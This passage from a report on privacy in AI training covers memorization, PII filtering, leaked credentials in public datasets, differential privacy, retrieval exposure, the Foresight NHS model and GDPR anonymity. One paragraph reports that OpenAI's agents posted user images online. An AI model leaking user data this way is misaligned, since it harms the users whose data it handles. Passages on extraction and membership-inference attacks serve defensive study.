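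By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its API or its business, enterprise and healthcare products, and Anthropic excludes data from its commercial services. A doctor who pastes a patient's note into a personal ChatGPT account may therefore be adding it to OpenAI's training data. The same note sent through the hospital's business account stays out by default, and the patient has no say in either case.

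A person who opts out can withdraw their own conversations, but not a friend's conversation about them. Brown and colleagues found the same weakness in privacy guarantees for individual authors.

### What developers publish about memorization

Most published memorization rates are for open-weight models, which outsiders could test anyway. Google has reported rates for its Gemma models, and Meta reported them for Llama 3 in 2024. For closed models, much of the public evidence comes from outsiders. For example, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four production systems.

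OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but its help page gives no measure of how much remains. None of the four companies appears to have reported using DP to train a flagship chatbot or to fine-tune one on users' conversations.

These models may not leak users' chats, even without a formal guarantee. Developers filter and deduplicate their data, and a typical conversation occurs only once, which makes memorization less likely. But outsiders cannot check whether closed models leak chats, because a proper test requires knowing which conversations the company used. A company could measure leakage without exposing anyone by planting made-up "canary" conversations in its training data and publishing the share that attackers recover.

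### Filtering personal details

Filtering removes personal details before training. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that marks eight kinds of text for removal: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a hospital could remove personal details from its notes without sending the notes elsewhere.

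On a standard benchmark of artificial text, the filter found 98% of the personal details, counted by token, and 94% of what it marked was correct. It did less well without contextual clues. OpenAI's model card (2026) compares sentences such as "This is my home landline number", followed by the number, with the number alone. The table shows the percentage of details the filter found.

| Type of detail | Clue before the detail | Detail alone |
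|---|---|---|
| Names | 99 | 89 |
| Phone numbers | 92 | 32 |
| Dates | 89 | 22 |
| Passwords and keys | 71 | 36 |
| Addresses | 41 | 21 |
| All eight types | 86 | 58 |

Clinical notes may label some personal details, such as a date of birth on a form, and give others without explanation, such as a phone number in a doctor's remark. On a set of artificial medical consultations and legal questions, OpenAI's filter found 80% of the details before fine-tuning and 96% after training on a tenth of the examples. A hospital would need to label some of its own notes to get the better result. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymization tool and recommends human review for medical work.

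If a patient's name appears in 14 notes and the filter misses each occurrence independently 2% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 25%. But a name that remains once is much less likely to be memorized than one repeated 14 times, so an imperfect filter still reduces the risk. Like deduplication, it reduces repetition, and it can catch repeated names even in notes that different doctors have worded differently.

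The filter leaves diagnoses in place because its eight categories don't include medical facts, which the model needs to learn from. A rare diagnosis can identify a patient even in a note without a name. Filtering therefore defends well against an attacker who prompts the model with a patient's name and date of birth, but poorly against one who already knows the patient's medical history.

### Secrets in public data

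Public data can contain sensitive information, though developers often treat it as safe to train on without protection. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI training data. In 7.6 petabytes of files, it found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). They included 8,557 keys to Google cloud accounts and 8,594 database logins. One credential gave access to a store of personal information that Ayrey estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population.

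That is roughly one working credential for every 34 gigabytes, excluding expired ones and any that the software could not recognise. The figure also excludes medical details and private letters, which software cannot verify by logging in.

A private conversation can become public training data. In one case, someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code containing a key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a research collection of a million chatbot conversations, and other datasets then copied it about 18 times. Each additional copy in a model's training data makes memorization more likely. Deduplication would remove exact duplicates but normally leave one copy.

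The scan does not show that any model memorized these credentials, and an attacker could search the datasets more easily than extract them from a model. Training still matters because a model can retain information after a dataset's owner deletes it. A company can revoke a leaked key, which makes the memorized copy useless, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

### DP for the whole model

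Organisations that want a model to use sensitive data have three main options. The most thorough is to train the whole model with DP, as Google did with VaultGemma. The guarantee then covers all the training data, including secrets in public text, as long as each secret appears in few privacy units.

VaultGemma's loss of capability makes private training unattractive to frontier developers. McKenna and colleagues' scaling laws suggest that text from a billion people would be enough to train a private model of about a billion parameters, so even a chatbot with a billion users could not supply enough data for a frontier model with a strong user-level privacy guarantee.

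Choosing the privacy unit is also hard for web text, because there is no reliable list of the people it describes. It is easier for chat logs, since each belongs to an account, and easier still for medical records. This makes DP for the whole model more realistic for a specialised health model than for a general chatbot.

### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Developers can reduce the amount of private training by starting from a model pretrained without DP and applying DP only while fine-tuning on the sensitive data. Google already does this for Gboard. It pretrains the keyboard models on C4, a collection of public web pages, which saves about 1,000 rounds of private training. The published ε covers only what users type.

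In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini raised three objections to this approach. One is that people did not necessarily agree to make public the text about them on the web, and may not want a model to repeat it. If a developer calls the resulting model "private" and it outputs someone's phone number from an old web page, people may stop trusting DP.

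They also argue that the usual experiments overstate how well the method works, because the "public" pretraining data often closely resembles the "private" test data. The chest X-ray results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fit this concern, since DP reduced accuracy far less after pretraining on other hospitals' X-rays than after pretraining on everyday photographs. A hospital that studies a disease with no public image collection can expect the larger loss of accuracy.

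Their remaining objection is that the best pretrained models are often too large for an organisation's own computers, so people may have to send private data to a cloud company to use a "private" model. Small open-weight models weaken this objection, since a hospital can fine-tune and run a model with a few billion parameters itself.

The main objection matters less for a hospital that uses its patients' notes only for fine-tuning than for a company that pretrains on its users' public posts. The privacy guarantee does not protect people whose details were in the pretraining text, but the hospital did not expose those people and could not protect them by refusing to use the model. An accurate description would say that the guarantee covers the patients' notes but not the pretraining data.

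### Keeping the data out of the weights

A hospital can also avoid training on its notes by using retrieval, which keeps them in a database. When a doctor asks a question, software finds the relevant notes and puts them in the model's prompt. The model uses them for that answer but does not store them in its weights.

This has practical advantages that neither kind of DP training offers. The database can check whether the doctor has permission to read a patient's file before the model receives anything. Deleting a note removes it from all later answers. The model can also state a fact that occurs in only one note, such as a patient's rare drug reaction, whereas DP training is designed to prevent a model from doing so.

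However, the notes remain exposed in storage and in transit, since each prompt now carries readable patient data to whoever runs the model. The security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts by sending nearly two million of them to AI services, each containing a unique planted secret. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the researchers traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model and found that at least three AI providers had been breached without knowing it. Attackers tried some of the stolen keys within hours.

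Some customers pay for "zero data retention", a promise that a provider will not store their prompts. One AI lab still collected the links planted in about two thirds of the prompts marked this way. Many of the routes passed through resellers that forward requests to the cheapest provider, so a hospital with a direct contract would face fewer intermediaries. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that block secrets before they reach a prompt, but the evidence comes from Dragos's planted secrets, each of which appeared in only one request.

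A company that keeps user data can also leak it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The company declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. DP training would not have prevented this, because the agents could post the images without having memorized them.

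Companies may also keep prompts to check for misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been able to retain customers' data from its Fable model for this purpose, and some business customers have responded by restricting which models their staff can use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Anthropic says it does not train on business customers' data by default.

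Developers are trying to reduce this exposure with protected systems. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to detect misuse without exposing sensitive conversations. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced protected storage for what an assistant remembers about its user. A hospital can avoid sending data to an outside company by running an open-weight model on its own servers, though the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

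Retrieval works for questions about a particular patient. But a model has to train on patient records to learn patterns from millions of patients, such as which combinations of symptoms and drugs precede a heart attack, because no prompt can hold that many records.

### Foresight and the English health records

Researchers at University College London and King's College London designed Foresight to predict future illnesses by continuing a patient's medical history, much as a language model continues a sentence. They trained an early version on records from London hospitals and a US dataset. In May 2025 they announced a national version, built on Meta's Llama 2 and trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England.

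The team removed names and other direct identifiers but used none of the three options. It kept both the data and the model inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, the body in charge of the health service. Approved researchers could work with the model there but could not take it out. The project's permission covered only research related to COVID-19.

Confinement is a strong protection while it lasts. The attacks on medical models described earlier all need access to the model, and an approved researcher who tried one would leave traces. But confinement also keeps the model from helping doctors in ordinary clinics, which is the use that would justify it. Once thousands of clinicians can query such a model, its safety depends on what it has memorized.

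De-identification alone does not settle that question. Stibbe and colleagues' audit of a 50-million-parameter model trained on coded records was reassuring, but Knolle and colleagues' classifiers exposed a few patients almost completely. If one person in 10,000 were that exposed, a dataset of 57 million people would include 5,700 such cases.

Patient-level DP should also reduce a model's performance least when the dataset is national. For text from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best private model would have 114 million parameters, more than twice as many as the model Stibbe and colleagues trained. Medical codes differ from ordinary text, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a useful private model may be feasible at this scale.

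NHS England paused the project in June 2025, after organisations representing family doctors said they had not known it was using records collected from their practices for pandemic research. The technical question was still unsettled. DP would not have resolved the complaint about consent, because it limits what a model reveals about a patient but does not give anyone permission to use the patient's records.

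### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not cover anonymous information. For personal data, it sets duties for those who process it, such as having a legal basis and responding to deletion requests. Whether a trained model itself contains personal data therefore matters to anyone who wants to share it.

Regulators have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only weights and statistical relationships between tokens. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter position in December 2024, concluding in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case separately.

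The Board set two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to give out information about people in its training data cannot qualify.

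A developer can show that a model meets the conditions by pointing to how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as DP, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat training text. The Board also expects documentation that an authority can check. It did not set a maximum ε or an acceptable success rate for attacks.

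Average attack results are weak evidence for this test, since the law protects each individual. A patient-level guarantee with a small ε is much stronger evidence, because it covers every patient and every attack. A guarantee for single notes is weaker for patients with long histories. Output filters may make extraction through queries unlikely, but they do little to protect a model whose weights are public.

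Federated learning does not satisfy either condition by itself, and the Swedish heart-failure pilot shows that a regulator may also examine the updates.

Later developments could make the test depend more on who holds the model. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one recipient but not another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR.

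On that reasoning, a clinic that downloads a hospital's model might be in a different legal position from the hospital, which still has the original notes and could match the model's output to a patient. But the clinic may know its patients' names, birth dates and appointments, and Ronaghi and colleagues used those details to retrieve copied passages from a model's training notes.
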